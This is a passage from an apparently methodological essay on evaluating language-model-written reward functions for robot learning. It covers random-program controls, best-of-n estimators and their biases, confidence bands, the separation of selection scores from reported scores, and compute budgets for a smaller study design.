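To test the model's first drafts, a program can generate rewards by combining randomly chosen quantities from the environment with random weights, much as Niekum's genetic programming did. If the best of 16 such rewards reaches 0.58 in the cabinet example, the model's 0.62 is only slightly better than blind search with F. If the best reaches only 0.05, nearly all of the model's result depends on the model's prior knowledge.

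Researchers can test a model's revisions by keeping its first round of rewards and using a program to generate the later rounds. The program might multiply each weight by a random factor between one third and three, and occasionally delete a term. If the program's rewards improve as much as the model's, the feedback gave the model little benefit beyond what random variation and selection can provide.

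A screen that takes little compute would make random programs a stronger control. During the development of ERA-U, the BIRD researchers checked whether each candidate reward gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. None of roughly 600 model-written rewards failed. A random reward with weights equally likely to be positive or negative would fail about half the time, because reversing the signs of a reward that fails produces one that passes. The control could therefore reverse the signs of any reward that fails, although it would then be using expert demonstrations.

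Two results from Ma and colleagues come close to such a control. When they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the nine Isaac Gym tasks. They take this as a sign that Eureka works with models of varying quality. It also suggests that on these tasks, a search guided by F can beat the human reward without an especially good model writing the rewards.

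The comparison with Language to Rewards points the other way. With 80 candidates per task, it did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. On complex tasks it did much worse, and it was already behind after Eureka's first round, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards. Its templates contained parts of the human rewards, so useful components and many attempts weren't enough. Assuming its best candidates were also selected using F, this is evidence that the freedom to write new code matters on hard tasks.

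Neither experiment removes the language model, so they can't show how well a search with F would do without one.

### One pool, every value of n

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Show Your Work* how to estimate the results for every n from one set of runs, which avoids the waste of running a separate search for each. They used the method to compare language-processing systems whose researchers had tried different numbers of training settings, but it also works for rewards.

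Suppose a pool contains B candidates, with scores sorted from the lowest, v₍₁₎, to the highest, v₍B₎. The expected best of n is approximately

$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random picks from the pool, with repeats allowed, all come from the lowest i candidates. The bracket is therefore the chance that candidate i is the best of the n picks. At n = 1, the formula gives the average of the pool, so the curve begins with the single-draw result that reward-design papers usually leave out.

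In one comparison, Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings each for a simple statistical classifier and a neural network. The classifier had the higher expected accuracy for up to 10 tries, and the neural network did better with more. Reporting only the best of the 50 results would have hidden the classifier's advantage when few settings are tried.

For rewards, the score that selects a candidate should differ from the score that researchers report. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, describe a version of the formula for this purpose. It sorts the candidates by the selection score but averages the other score, using the same weights. Here are four invented rewards for the cabinet:

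| Reward | F in the search | F after retraining | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4th |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1st |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3rd |
| D | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2nd |

With B = 4 and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. Sorting by F gives a weighted average of 0.61 for the search scores and 0.56 for the retrained scores, and the second is the fairer estimate. Sorting by the judge's ranking gives about 0.48 for the retrained scores, hardly better than the 0.45 for a random pick. One pool per writer can therefore fill a whole row of the crossed table.

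If both scores are normally distributed, Bajgar and colleagues' estimate becomes

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the retrained scores, ρ is their correlation with the selection score, and m_n is the expected maximum from the earlier formulas. This can save computation, because researchers can estimate all three quantities by retraining a random sample of the pool. It also makes a useless selection signal easy to spot. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments with text-reading systems, the correlation between the selection score and the final score was almost zero, so picking the "best" system achieved very little.

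Like the earlier selection formulas, these estimates assume independent candidates, so they suit first drafts but not revisions. For searches with several rounds, BIRD instead takes the best score among a run's first 16 candidates as its result for a budget of 16. This works only if the planned length of the search doesn't affect its early rounds. RF-Agent probably doesn't meet this condition, because the weight it gives to exploration shrinks as the search proceeds.

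### How far to trust the curve

The estimator has drawn a series of replies. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that for n above 1 it is too low on average, because it allows the same candidate to be picked more than once. Their alternative averages the maximum over every group of n different candidates:

$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

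For the four search scores above, this gives 0.67 instead of 0.61. In one simulation with 25 runs per system, the original formula on average put two systems in the wrong order for n between 20 and 25. Tang and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, a common way to get confidence intervals by resampling the data. With 50 runs, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time by n = 20.

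Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, acknowledged that their formula was biased but still recommended it. The unbiased formula varies more from sample to sample, and its typical error was larger in their simulation. It also picked the worse of two systems more often when n equaled the full pool size, for pools of 15 to 30.

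The choice of formula matters less than the size of the pool. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) reanalysed the data that Tang and colleagues had used. With either formula, two samples of 25 runs per system led to opposite conclusions about whether one system ever overtook the other.

Lourie and colleagues recommend the median best of n instead of the mean, which makes the problem easy to see. The best of n stays below a given score only if all n candidates do. The median best of n is therefore the score that a single candidate stays below with probability

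$$0.5^{1/n}$$

The median best of 16 randomly drawn rewards falls at the 0.958 quantile, so the result depends on roughly the top 4 percent of rewards. A pool of 25 contains about one such reward, and a pool of 48 contains about two. A pool of 16 is fine for estimating the average reward but very weak for estimating the best of 16.

Lourie and colleagues also provide confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once, and free software to compute them. They tentatively call the evidence for a difference strong if two bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and fair if each band excludes the other's central estimate. The bands apply when the same score is used for selecting and reporting. For retrained scores, repeating the whole search several times measures uncertainty more directly.

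### When selecting by the metric is legitimate

An engineer who has a metric they trust should use it to select rewards, because ignoring useful information would produce a worse policy.

An engineer needs to know whether a language model is the best way to use a given number of training runs and queries to F. Perez and colleagues argue similarly that a few-shot method that uses many labelled examples to choose its prompt should be compared with ordinary learning from all those examples. For reward design, the baselines include random search and tuning the weights of the human reward, as *REvolve* did for driving.

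Bajgar and colleagues add that the best of n suits a product that a company trains several times and then uses for a long time. If the company can train only once for each customer, the average reward matters more. A robot maker could be in either position, so a study that reports the whole curve is useful in both cases.

Selecting by F is misleading when researchers use the result to claim that a model can design rewards for tasks without a metric, or that it understands a task better than the expert. It is also risky if the metric misses part of what people want, as HumanoidBench's reference reward does. An engineer should watch the selected policy before trusting its score.

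### Costs and a smaller version

BIRD gives some idea of how much computing is needed. Its Meta-World comparison trained roughly 28,000 policies and took about 4,200 hours on eight-processor slices of a server, or about nine minutes per policy. On HumanoidBench, each policy took about 35 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

A full version of the crossed design might use three pools of 48 rewards each, drawn from the model, human variants and random programs. Training each reward once for selection and once for reporting would take 288 runs per task. Those runs would take about 43 hours on one server slice for a Meta-World task, or 170 GPU hours for a HumanoidBench task. Ten Meta-World tasks would need about a tenth of the computation that BIRD used on that benchmark. If people wrote the 48 human rewards from scratch, their time would probably cost far more than the computation.

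A group with one machine and a couple of days could do the following on five tasks where the reference reward sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails:

1. Draw 16 rewards from the model with the same prompt and no feedback, and train one policy on each.
2. Train one policy on the reference reward and one on each of 15 versions with randomly changed weights.
3. Use F to pick the best of each 16, and retrain both winners five times.
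4. Train five more policies on the unchanged reference reward.

This takes 47 runs per task, or about 35 hours for five Meta-World tasks. It leaves out the judge, the random programs and the human raters, so it can't test claims about metric-free design. With the spreads in the cabinet example, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the gap between the model's average draft and the reference reward. For the gap between the two winners, it would be about 0.07, too large to detect a difference of 0.04.

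Some of the missing evidence requires no new training. The first rounds of Eureka's searches produced up to 80 scored first drafts for each of the 29 tasks. If Ma and colleagues still have those scores, publishing them would show how GPT-4's average first draft compares with the human reward on every task, and would give a reasonable best-of-n curve up to about 25 candidates.
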